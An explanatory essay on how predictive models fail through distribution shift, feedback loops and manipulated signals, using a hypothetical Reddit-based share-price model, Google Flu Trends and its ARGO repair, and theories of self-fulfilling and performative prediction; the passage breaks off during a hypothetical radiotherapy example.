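# Feedback Loops and Manipulated Signals in Predictive Models

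## How a predictive model depends on its signals

A predictive model is a rule that estimates a future outcome from quantities that can be observed today. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge, and traders to estimate where a price will go. A computer usually derives the rule from past cases in which both the quantities and the outcome were recorded, and the model's owner then relies on the same pattern for new cases.

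That reliance can go wrong in several ways. The observed quantities can change in meaning. People who act on a forecast can change the outcome it predicted. The records that feed a model can come to reflect the model's own use, and people who gain from a particular forecast can fake the data behind it. Following one simple model from its construction to its daily use shows where each failure can occur.

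### Forecasting a share price from mention counts

Suppose a small trading firm wants to forecast a share's daily return, the percentage change in its price from one day's close to the next. The firm thinks people talk about a share before they buy it, so each day it counts the posts that mention the share on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for amateur traders. The mention count is the model's *signal*, an observable quantity that the model takes as input. The next day's return is the *target*, the outcome the firm wants to predict. Kmak, Chmurzyński and colleagues (2025) tested a similar signal in *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment*, which examined comment volume, among other measures, as a predictor of the share prices of GameStop and AMC Entertainment.

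Mentions of a share are hard to count because some ticker symbols, the short codes under which shares trade, are also ordinary words, such as ON, or forum slang, such as DD for "due diligence". In *More Mentions, Less Information?*, Zheng (2026) matched WallStreetBets posts from 2012 to 2022 to ticker symbols. If posters wrote a common string as a cashtag, with a dollar sign in front, less than 5% of the time, Zheng counted it only when the dollar sign was there. Tesla's ticker appeared as a cashtag in 27% of its mentions, and DD in 0.1%. Identical reposts counted once per share per day, while reworded copies counted separately. Saturday posts went into Monday's total. Each rule is sensible, but a firm that chose different ones would get a different signal from the same forum.

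The firm wants to measure attention, or more exactly how many people are close to buying. It cannot observe this directly, so it uses the mention count as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Attention has other proxies too; *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) cites work that measured the attention of small investors by the volume of Google searches. Targets can also be proxies. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the example of a lender who wants to know an applicant's capacity to repay, which nobody can observe. The lender sees a credit score beforehand and whether the loan was repaid afterwards, and both are imperfect measures of that capacity.

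Posts are an especially indirect kind of proxy. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017) compares the users of a platform to a network of sensors, except that users read and answer each other, so one user's error can spread to others in a way that a faulty thermometer's does not. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, Reddit users who were building on one another's posts wrongly settled on a missing man as the main suspect. Likewise, a thousand posts about a stock may reflect a thousand separate judgements or one judgement and 999 reactions to it, and counting the posts won't reveal which.

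### Training, testing, deployment and retraining

The firm collects 250 trading days of data, roughly a year. Each day supplies one pair: the number of mentions up to the market's close, and the return over the following day. *Training* means choosing the rule that best fits these pairs. With a straight line as the rule, the model is

forecast return = a + b × mentions,

and the computer picks the values of a and b that make the average squared gap between forecast and actual return as small as possible over the 250 days. Say the counts ranged from 20 to 400 and the fit came out at a = −0.1% and b = 0.002%. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) A day with 50 mentions then gives a forecast of zero, and a day with 200 mentions gives a forecast of +0.3%.

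A good fit on those 250 days is weak evidence that the model can forecast, because the computer chose a and b to fit those days. The firm therefore tests the model on held-out data, meaning data not used in the fitting, such as the next 60 trading days. It compares the model's errors with those of a simple baseline, such as always forecasting the average return. The held-out days should come after the training days, because the firm will have to forecast future returns from past data. Zheng keeps the same order over longer periods, using two years for training, the next year for choosing the model's settings and the year after that for testing, then moving the whole window forward by a year.

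*Deployment* is the step at which people or machines begin to act on the predictions. The firm's program computes the forecast overnight, and if the forecast exceeds 0.2%, which happens above 150 mentions, the firm buys the share the next morning. The forecast affects the market only when the firm acts on it.

Markets change, so every three months the firm refits the line to the latest 250 days. *Retraining* means fitting a model again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. After the first three months, about a quarter of the training window comes from days when the firm was already trading on the model, and after a year all of it does.

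### The assumption that past and future match

Predicting a target from signals depends on the assumption that the relation between them is the same in use as it was during training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual formal version, in which new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training cases. A difference between the two distributions is called a *distribution shift*. The chapter also explains why some such assumption is unavoidable. If tomorrow every cat counted as a dog and every dog as a cat, but the photographs stayed the same, no one could detect the change by inspecting the photographs.

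It helps to split the distribution into two parts:

P(signal, target) = P(signal) × P(target | signal).

P(signal) describes how often each mention count occurs, and P(target | signal) describes which returns follow a given count. Either can change while the other stays the same.

The first case is a change in P(signal). If a celebrity posts about the share and the count jumps to 5,000, the line gives a forecast of +9.9%. Nothing in the training year supports that figure, because the highest count that year was 400. Perhaps returns level off beyond 500 mentions, or turn negative. The true relation may be unchanged, but the firm has never observed that part of it. Large error on cases unlike those in the training data is called an *out-of-distribution failure*. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard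 to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and still been of little use on the intended patients.

The counts can also stay the same while their meaning changes. During the training year, 200 mentions mostly came from people recommending the share. Then the company's auditor resigns, and the next 200 mentions come from people warning each other to sell. The model still forecasts a return of +0.3%. A check for unusual inputs would find nothing, because 200 is well within the training range. Only the returns that follow can reveal the problem, and by then the firm has already bought the share.

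Statisticians usually call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift and a change in what the inputs imply concept shift, but usage varies. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the target also changes, and proposes "pure covariate drift" for when that relation stays the same. If only the inputs have changed, the firm can refit the line with more weight on past days that resemble current ones, provided such days exist. If no past day had more than 400 mentions, reweighting won't help with a day that has 5,000. If what the inputs imply has changed, the firm generally needs new outcomes to learn from.

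Some shifts would happen without the model, while others are caused by it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) illustrates the difference with hospitals. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whether or not anyone is forecasting. But if a model flags a patient as likely to return, and the hospital responds with follow-up care that works, patients with the same characteristics will return less often than they did in the training data. The model has then caused a concept shift. As *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) points out, this can happen even when the inputs have not shifted at all.

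### Why past data cannot show the reaction

Testing on the 60 held-out days cannot reveal this, because the recorded prices come from a market without the firm's orders. Suppose the model would have triggered a purchase on 20 of those days. The firm bought nothing on those 20 days, so the test measures how well the model forecasts prices when nobody uses it. Ten more years of such data would not help. More generally, *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) notes that developers usually tune predictive models on data from before the models had any influence.

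This problem has long been familiar in finance, where traders routinely test strategies against old prices, a practice known as backtesting. *BSE* (2018), which presents a simulated stock exchange, explains that in a conventional backtest the next price comes from the historical record, whether the strategy sells one share or 10 million. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) built a more careful version that replays the original buy and sell orders, so that a large order at least uses up the available offers and moves the price mechanically. The orders that follow, however, are still largely those of the original day, placed by traders who never saw the added order. A strategy tuned in such a replay may therefore exploit price patterns that would vanish once other traders responded.

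The error from ignoring the market's reaction to a firm's own orders depends on how large those orders are relative to trading volume. A firm that buys a hundred shares of a heavily traded company will barely affect the market, and its backtest may be close to right. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), which also assumes that the market does not react to its simulated orders, calls that assumption mild when the orders make up 4.5% of trading volume and strained at 6.9%.

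The firm cannot run the same year twice, once with its purchases and once without, and real market data doesn't show how other traders would have reacted to those purchases. *ABIDES* (2019) starts from this limitation and simulates a market in which artificial traders do respond. Balch and colleagues also use this method, and concede that its main weakness is that it is unclear whether the artificial market is realistic.

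### Where the share model can fail

In the simplest cases, a model's signals change even though nobody is reacting to the model. The forum may change. In Zheng's data the number of different securities mentioned on an average trading day rose from about 56 in 2015–2019 to about 173 in 2020–2022, so a line fitted in the earlier period would have been applied to a much busier forum in the later one. The method of counting may also change without anyone telling the firm. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, warn about input signals that belong to another team or company, because even an improvement to such a signal can do damage. Suppose the firm's share trades under the code ON, and its data supplier stops counting the capitalised English word as a mention of the share. The daily count drops from 200 to 40. Because the line was fitted to counts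 that included the word, the forecast falls from +0.3% to −0.02%, although nobody's opinion of the share has changed.

The firm's own trades can also affect the result. When it buys in the morning, the purchase pushes the price up and raises the day's return, so the forecast looks better than it was. This is a case of reflexivity, the two-way influence between beliefs about a social system and the system itself. Social scientists debated this difficulty throughout the twentieth century, as Perdomo (2025) recalls in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Even a small firm can face this problem if others behave as it does. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment companies, each with its own prediction model. An improvement or a bug in one model changes how the other company trades, even if neither company knows that the other has a model.

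Using the model also changes the data that gets recorded. When the price rises, forum users post about it, which raises the next day's count of mentions. The higher count produces a higher forecast, and the firm buys again. Retraining then adds these days to the data as further evidence that mentions precede gains. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's predictions affect the data or outcomes that later train or test it. Pagan and colleagues classify such loops by the part of the process that a decision affects: who turns up to be assessed, their real characteristics, the measured signals, the outcome, or the stock of training data. The last type would arise here if the firm followed many shares and, to save money, stopped buying data on those with low forecasts, so that it never found out which of them later rose.

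Finally, someone may interfere on purpose. A person who wants to sell a large holding and suspects that trading programs track the forum could pay for 300 posts. On a quiet day with 100 genuine mentions, this would raise the forecast from +0.1% to +0.7%, and the firm would buy what the seller is selling. A trader with a bet on the closing price could instead manipulate the outcome by placing a burst of orders in the last minutes of the day. The resulting official return would enter the firm's training data like any other, but it is weak evidence of what mentions lead to.

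Unintended loops and deliberate manipulation can be hard to tell apart in the data, since three hundred paid posts and three hundred excited ones give the same count. They differ in why people act. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends drivers leaving a concert down the fastest road until that road jams. The drivers only want to get home and aren't trying to spoil the prediction. The students in Pagan and colleagues, by contrast, train for an admissions test without becoming any better qualified for college. They act because of how the college decides, and they want it to decide in their favor. A range of conduct, some of it legal, lies between what these students do and buying fake posts. People often apply Goodhart's law to this range, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it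 becomes a target.

The difference in motive affects how people respond to a fix. If the firm finds that its own purchases are driving up the mention count, it can trade less or correct for the effect, and the forum's users will not try to get around the correction. But if the firm starts to ignore posts from new accounts, a manipulator can buy old accounts.

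## Signals whose meaning shifts after training

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, used Google searches to estimate how much flu was circulating. It is probably the best-documented case of signals that changed meaning after training, because an official figure for the same quantity came out a week or two after each estimate and anyone could compare the two.

The official figure came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, a network of doctors tells the CDC what share of their patients have an influenza-like illness, meaning symptoms such as fever and cough, which flu and other infections can both cause. The CDC took one to two weeks to publish that share, so Google used its model to try to estimate it for the current week, a task forecasters call nowcasting.

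### Choosing 45 searches from 50 million

The original method appears in Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. The team took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. For each one it computed a weekly query fraction, the number of times people in a region typed that exact phrase divided by all searches in the region. It then tried each query alone in the model

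logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, Q is the query fraction and ε is the error. The logit of a share x is ln(x / (1 − x)), a transformation that keeps a straight-line model from estimating a share below 0% or above 100%.

The training data covered 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007 in each of nine regions. For each query, the computer fitted the line to three quarters of the weeks and measured the correlation between estimates and official figures on the remaining quarter, repeating this until each quarter had been held out once. Four rounds in nine regions produced 36 correlations per query, and the team ranked the queries by the average of these correlations after a standard transformation. This required fitting 450 million models. The team then added together the query fractions of the highest-ranked queries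 and found that the sum of the top 45 best matched the official figures for the held-out weeks. They fitted the final line to 1,152 points, one for each week in each region.

With so many candidates, some will match by luck. If only one unrelated query in a million followed the flu curve closely, there would be 50 such queries, enough to fill all 45 places. The 1,152 points are also weaker evidence than they look, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other, the regions tend to have flu at the same time, and all the data came from four winters. Searches about things Americans do mainly in winter can fit such a curve. "High school basketball" was among the topics in the top 100, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st. The cutoff at 45 excluded both. None of the 45 chosen queries was plainly unrelated to flu, but 19 of the next 55 were.

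Testing on held-out weeks works well for catching a query that matched one winter by accident, but poorly for catching one that rises every winter for some reason other than flu, because the held-out weeks come from flu season too. The final test had the same weakness. It used 42 later weeks that the team had kept aside, and the average correlation with the official figures was 0.97. Ginsberg and colleagues did warn that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates too high.

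### The missed outbreak and the overestimates

The first large error was in the opposite direction. A new H1N1 virus, swine flu, reached the United States in the spring of 2009, and Flu Trends barely detected it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the estimates with medical records. Nationally, influenza-like illness peaked at 2.7% of visits, while the Flu Trends estimate peaked at 1.5%. The service detected about 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level. In New York City, influenza-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the estimate reached 1.4%.

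In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), from Google and the CDC, looked for the cause. Queries about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, supplied 48% of the search volume in the original model. During the outbreak, people made fewer of these searches than expected from the official flu figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked those figures well. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer. They also cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, in which case the model's target had shifted as well as its signals.

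In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original. For the first wave of the outbreak, the correlation with official figures rose from 0.29 under the old model to 0.95 under the new one. But Google had trained the new model on that wave, so the 0.95 measures how well it fitted known data. Olson and colleagues report that the new model accounted for 94% of the variation in the national figures over the period used to build it, but only 73% in live use afterwards.

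Then the estimates became too high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) count 100 overestimates in the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013 in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was about 65% above the CDC's figure. The error was largest in the week beginning 13 January 2013, when, according to Google's engineers, Flu Trends put influenza-like illness at 10.56% of visits and the CDC put it at 4.52%. The gap between the two peaks was smaller, 10.6% against 6.1%, because the CDC's figure had peaked three weeks earlier. Correlation would have given little warning of these errors, since an estimate that is always double the true value correlates with it perfectly. Flu Trends still accounted for 90% of the variation in the CDC's national figures over the 2012–13 season.

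### Three explanations for the error

Lazer and colleagues partly blame what they call "big data hubris", the belief that a very large data set can replace conventional measurement. Google had matched a huge number of queries to a small set of official figures, which made overfitting more likely, and its model then did not use the CDC's latest reports.

"The Parable of Google Flu" also attributes part of Google Flu Trends' error to changes in the search service. It calls the effect "blue team" when a platform's engineers alter the data while improving the product, and "red team" when users manipulate the data for their own ends.

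For Google Flu Trends, the evidence concerns changes Google made to its own search service ("blue team" changes). In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it now listed possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who typed "flu" might now click on a suggestion to look up flu treatments, and if that phrase was in the model, Flu Trends would count the click as a sign of more flu. Searches for treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, did rise and fall with the model's errors. This pattern suggests that the changes affected the estimates, but that remains an inference because Google never published its full list of queries, so outsiders could not check whether the affected phrases were in it.

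Lazer and colleagues warned of "red team" manipulation but found no sign that anyone had tried it on Flu Trends. Their examples were campaigns and companies that pushed their topics up Twitter's trending list because journalists watched it, and people who spread rumours about shares. Manipulating a signal is more tempting when money is at stake, as with models that forecast the stock market from the mood of Twitter posts.

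*Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, argues that heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season led people who were worried but well to search for flu. The service had "spike detectors" to remove sudden surges, but the engineers had designed them for bursts of three to seven days, the usual length of a news story's effect, and this surge lasted all season. Google had seen the same problem on a small scale at the service's launch in 2008, when the New York Times printed one of the model's queries and searches for it rose at once. That was a reason to keep the list of queries secret, though secrecy also kept outsiders from finding errors.

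News coverage and the estimates may have reinforced each other. Duclos (2019) describes in *Algorithmic futures* how journalists used the service's record-breaking estimates in stories about how severe the season was, and those stories prompted more searches.

Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic also filled the news, and the model Google was using in 2013 handled both periods relatively well. Google's chart of coverage against error supposedly starts in 2004 but appears to plot coverage only from about 2010, so it leaves out both periods. The large percentage errors also began in 2011–12, before the coverage that was supposed to explain them. Copeland and colleagues' figures suggest that an out-of-date model was part of the problem. Retraining the same model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate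 for the worst week from 10.56% to 8.21%, removing about two fifths of the error.

Ormerod, Nyman and Bentley (2014), in *Nowcasting economic and social data*, tried to test whether people were searching because others were. They used the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread, in which

new searches = (p + q × share of searches already made) × searches still to come.

Here p measures independent searching and q measures social influence. Suppose an episode has a million searches in total. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, it starts at 20,000 searches a week and reaches 110,000 a week by the time half the searches have happened, so the curve rises to a peak before it falls. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.02, it starts at 200,000 a week and has fallen to 105,000 by the halfway point. The shape of the curve is therefore evidence of whether people searched independently or because of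 social influence.

The researchers fitted the model to two seasons in each of the United States, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, one in which Flu Trends had been accurate and one in which it had been far too high. In all four countries, p was larger in the accurate season and q was larger in the inaccurate one. This fits Google's account, but the test is weak. The researchers picked the eight episodes by looking at charts, and their "accurate" American season is 2011–12, for which Lazer and colleagues found an error of about 65%. The method is also hard to apply to an infectious disease. Flu spreads from person to person, so searches made only by sick people could rise and fall in the same pattern as searches made by people copying one another.

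### Repairs that use the official figures

Flu Trends could be wrong for two years because nothing in the model compared its estimates with the CDC's reports as they came in. The simplest fix is to make that comparison every week. By the week of 13 January 2013, the most recent CDC figure would have been roughly two weeks old. Flu Trends had estimated 8.62% for that earlier week and the CDC later reported 4.65%, so the estimate was 3.97 points too high. Subtracting 3.97 points from the new estimate of 10.56% gives 6.59%. That is still too high, but the error falls from about six points to about two, and the correction can be made without knowing whether news stories or search suggestions caused the error.

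Lazer and colleagues tested a fuller version on the 2013–14 season. To repair the service, Google had by then damped surges that coincided with news coverage and changed the statistical method. The service's estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Its average error was 0.211 percentage points. A model without search data, using only older CDC figures and the time of year, did almost as well at 0.233. A regression that combined the search estimate, the older CDC figures, the season and Flu Trends' own recent errors reduced the average error to 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to rule out luck, but the improvement also held across the regions, where it was statistically significant.

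Correcting the total treats every query alike, although searches for treatments may have become misleading while searches for symptoms stayed reliable. *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* therefore proposed a method that selects the individual queries again each week as new CDC figures arrive. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combined this with the record of past flu. ARGO stands for "autoregression with Google search data", and its estimate has the form

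flu this week = constant + weighted sum of past official figures + weighted sum of this week's query volumes.

ARGO re-estimates all its weights every week from the previous two years of data, so older search habits drop out of the training data. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to zero. ARGO kept an average of 14 of the 100 candidate queries each week.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods by root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. The table gives each error as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's CDC figure.

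| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 outbreak | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's CDC figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model using the last three CDC figures | 0.957 | 0.813 | 1.191 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.216 | 0.773 | 4.451 |
| Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures | 0.912 | 0.580 | 1.279 |
| Queries selected again each week | 0.915 | 0.833 | 1.090 |
| ARGO | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.687 |

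Over the whole period, the error of Flu Trends was more than twice that of a method that needs no model. ARGO's typical error was about 0.2 percentage points. The good scores for Flu Trends in the 2009 outbreak may overstate its accuracy, since they probably include weeks on which Google had trained the model. ARGO's results are all retrospective and come from its inventors, though they found that using the CDC's first, unrevised figures made almost no difference.

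ARGO still made errors when behaviour changed suddenly. At the start of the 2009 outbreak, past flu figures kept its estimate too low, but it recovered a week later by giving more weight to searches. In 2012–13, the surge in searches distorted the estimates of both ARGO and Flu Trends, but ARGO missed the timing of the peak by one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends.

All these repairs need an official figure that is trustworthy and not very late. Without one, ARGO could not tell a surge in worry from a surge in flu. Such figures can deteriorate, as they did for Covid-19. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) ends its American Covid data in May 2023 because authorities then changed how they gathered and reported cases so much that training became very difficult. Flu is also an easy case because it changes slowly, so last week's level is a fair guess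 at this week's. Yesterday's return on a share is a much poorer guide to today's. The trading firm could re-estimate its line every week, but it would gain little from adding past returns as a signal.

When each new measurement of the true outcome costs money, a model's owner has to decide how many to buy. *Some models are useful, but when?* (Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues, 2025) compares keeping a model as it is, recalibrating it with a few new outcomes, and refitting it from scratch, for researchers who use predicted outcomes as data in a further analysis. It scores each option by its expected error, with one penalty for ordinary sampling variation and another for uncertainty about how far the old model has decayed. Recalibration is cheap but incurs the second penalty, and a full refit does better when the change is rapid. In an application to flu data, keeping the old model unchanged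 was rarely reasonable.

### Search-based tracking in 2025 and 2026

Google closed Flu Trends in August 2015, but researchers still use Google Trends, its public index of search interest, to track disease. For example, *Paediatric invasive group A streptococcal infections and associations with viral infections* uses monthly searches on flu, bronchiolitis and chickenpox to estimate when the viruses that cause them were circulating in 15 European countries.

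Most checks of search data rely on doctor visits, which depend on who decides to seek care. Asplin, Fyles and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence*, used a better benchmark, a survey of randomly chosen households in England with 111,752 participants in the winter of 2023–24. They compared the growth rate of searches for each symptom with the growth rate of new cases, after shifting the two series to their best alignment. The correlation was 0.81 for sore throat but only 0.25 for shortness of breath. Searches lagged symptoms by 3 to 12 days, depending on the symptom, though the survey method probably overstated how long symptoms lasted, which would exaggerate the lag. Even so, a firm or health agency could not assume that because searches track one symptom well, they will also track another.

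Mesquita and colleagues revisit how to choose queries. They reasoned that illness and worry, which both increase in a pandemic, would produce different search patterns. They grouped 42 flu-related search terms by how their use rose and fell during the 2009–10 pandemic, then built models of the ordinary flu seasons that followed. A well-chosen group of terms gave more accurate and more stable estimates than all the terms together, and the same approach helped with Covid-19. Choosing terms this way addresses the original weakness of Flu Trends, since a term has to keep tracking illness even when the season and the public mood are both unusual.

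Yang and colleagues warned that ARGO would perform worse if Google changed how it displays health information, and Google has since changed its search page again. According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Google now places an AI-written summary above its ordinary results by default, and some people use chatbots instead of a search engine. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) reports that these summaries appear for health queries and that chatbots answer a growing number of health questions. A parent whose child has a fever might read the summary and not search again for treatments, or ask a chatbot, which adds nothing to Google's search counts. Flu searches could then fall even if flu did not. The search data in the European study, the English survey comparison and the work on pandemics all end by March 2024, before Google made the summaries a standard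 feature, so their results describe the older search page.

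## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

An overestimate from Google Flu Trends could prompt worried people to search online, but it could hardly affect how many people caught flu. Other forecasts have more influence over what they predict. Customers who read that their bank is likely to fail may withdraw their savings, and drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may avoid it. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction that influences the outcome it is about a *performative prediction*, though the idea is much older than the term.

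### Merton, Soros and MacKenzie

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is unsound. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank cannot pay everyone at once. A self-defeating prophecy leads people to act in ways that make it false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that prompts governments to act, which prevents many of those infections.

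Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first, which is hard to establish. A depositor who expects the other depositors to run is right if they do. A forecast that a bank will fail can also come true without having had any influence, because the bank may have been insolvent all along. Scholars also disagree about how far the idea extends. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". He first thought it distinguished social science from natural science, but later saw something equivalent in biology.

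The investor George Soros, whom Popper had taught, built a theory of markets on reflexivity in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Economists usually assume that prices tend towards a level set by underlying facts, such as a company's earnings. Soros argues that prices also change those facts. When house prices rise, banks lend more against houses, so buyers can pay more and prices rise again. When prices fall, banks lend less, so buyers can pay less and prices fall further. On this view, markets tend towards booms and busts that are more than noise around an equilibrium.

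Mainstream economists showed little interest in the theory for decades, though the 2008 crash changed that somewhat. The theory is hard to test because it predicts that a boom will eventually reverse, but not when, and it doesn't quantify how strongly prices affect the facts. Soros credits it with much of his success as a trader, but one investor's record is weak evidence for a general theory of markets.

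The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and the formula calculates what that right should cost. After an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, traders used the formula to look for options that seemed underpriced or overpriced, and their buying and selling moved prices towards the calculated values. As De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) recount in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, MacKenzie and Yuval Millo concluded that the model had "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. MacKenzie later distinguished this effect from two weaker ones. In the first, people merely use a model. In the second, using the model changes what they do but doesn't make the world more like the model.

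Prices might have approached the formula anyway, since trading became cheaper and easier in the same years and the formula assumes cheap, easy trading. After the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices moved away from the formula in a consistent pattern and stayed away, although traders still knew the formula. MacKenzie's history is therefore good evidence that a model can change a market, but weaker evidence that a model can keep the market in line with the model's assumptions.

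### When a public forecast can be correct

A forecast can still be right when people react to it, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed in 1954. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Simon considered voters who join the side that a poll shows winning, and voters who rally to the losing side. In either case, a pollster who knows how voters will react may be able to allow for the reaction in advance.

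The argument uses a *reaction function*, the rule that gives the true chance of an event for each forecast that might be published. Suppose a widely read analyst publishes a probability p that a share will rise tomorrow, and some readers buy because of it. Let the true chance of a rise then be

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If the analyst publishes 0.3, the true chance becomes 0.45, so the forecast is too low. If she publishes 0.9, the true chance becomes 0.75, so the forecast is too high. A correct forecast has to satisfy p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. At that value, the true chance after readers react equals the published forecast. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*.

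Some reaction functions have no fixed point. Suppose the regulars of a small bar read a forecast of the probability that it will be crowded tonight. They all go if the forecast is below 0.5 and all stay at home otherwise. A forecast of 0.2 fills the bar, making the true probability 1, while a forecast of 0.5 or 0.8 empties it, making the true probability 0. Any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong, however much she knows about the regulars.

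The two cases differ in whether the reaction function is continuous. On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the true chance on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The reaction function starts on the left side, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right side, at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In the bar's case, the curve jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of one half, passing the diagonal without meeting it.

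Continuity guarantees a fixed point, but a reaction function with a break may have one too. If everyone went to the bar when the forecast was above one half and nobody went otherwise, 0 and 1 would both be correct forecasts. A fixed point can also be hard to use even when the function is continuous. Suppose the regulars have slightly different thresholds, so that the chance of a crowd falls in a straight line from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0 at a forecast of 0.51. A forecast of 0.5 is correct, but a forecast of 0.505 produces a chance of 0.25, so moving the forecast by half a percentage point makes it wrong by about 25 points.

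Boeken and colleagues describe a solution for some cases without a fixed point. In their simplified Covid example, the government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works, so no single forecast can be correct. But a forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Both predictions remain true after the government reads them and chooses distancing. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures separately for different levels of emissions.

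Such *conditional forecasts* work only if the condition captures every way in which the forecast affects the outcome. If frightened people also stay at home without waiting for the government, infections depend on what they read as well as on official policy. Boeken and colleagues also mention that Covid forecasters took a simpler approach and forecast only a short time ahead, before policy changes could have much effect.

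A reaction function can also have several fixed points. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance becomes

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are correct if published. The newspaper would be accurate whether it reported a 10% or a 90% chance, so accuracy alone gives it no reason to choose between them, although the choice matters a great deal to the bank. There can be only one fixed point if a change in the forecast always changes the true chance by a smaller amount. The analyst's case meets this condition, because each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a percentage point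 to the true chance.

Morgenstern was therefore wrong that public forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves, but his pessimism has some basis in practice. To find 0.6, the analyst has to know the reaction function, but she normally sees the result of only one forecast at a time. Readers may also react differently once they have seen her record. For a similar reason, De Unánue and Sobrino object to treating such influence as a technical problem that an equilibrium solves. They recommend that institutions keep adjusting a model, because the model and the people it affects keep changing each other.

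### Accurate models that harm patients

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon wrote about forecasts that give the public a single number. A medical model instead makes a separate forecast for each patient, which may change how a doctor treats that patient. This change in treatment can harm patients while making the model appear to perform better.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy to relieve symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours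 respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it would help and giving it only to patients who gain nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how the usual test misses this. Among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months when everyone received radiotherapy. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group still survive, because radiotherapy made no difference to them, but only 20 of the fast group do, so 20 more people die.

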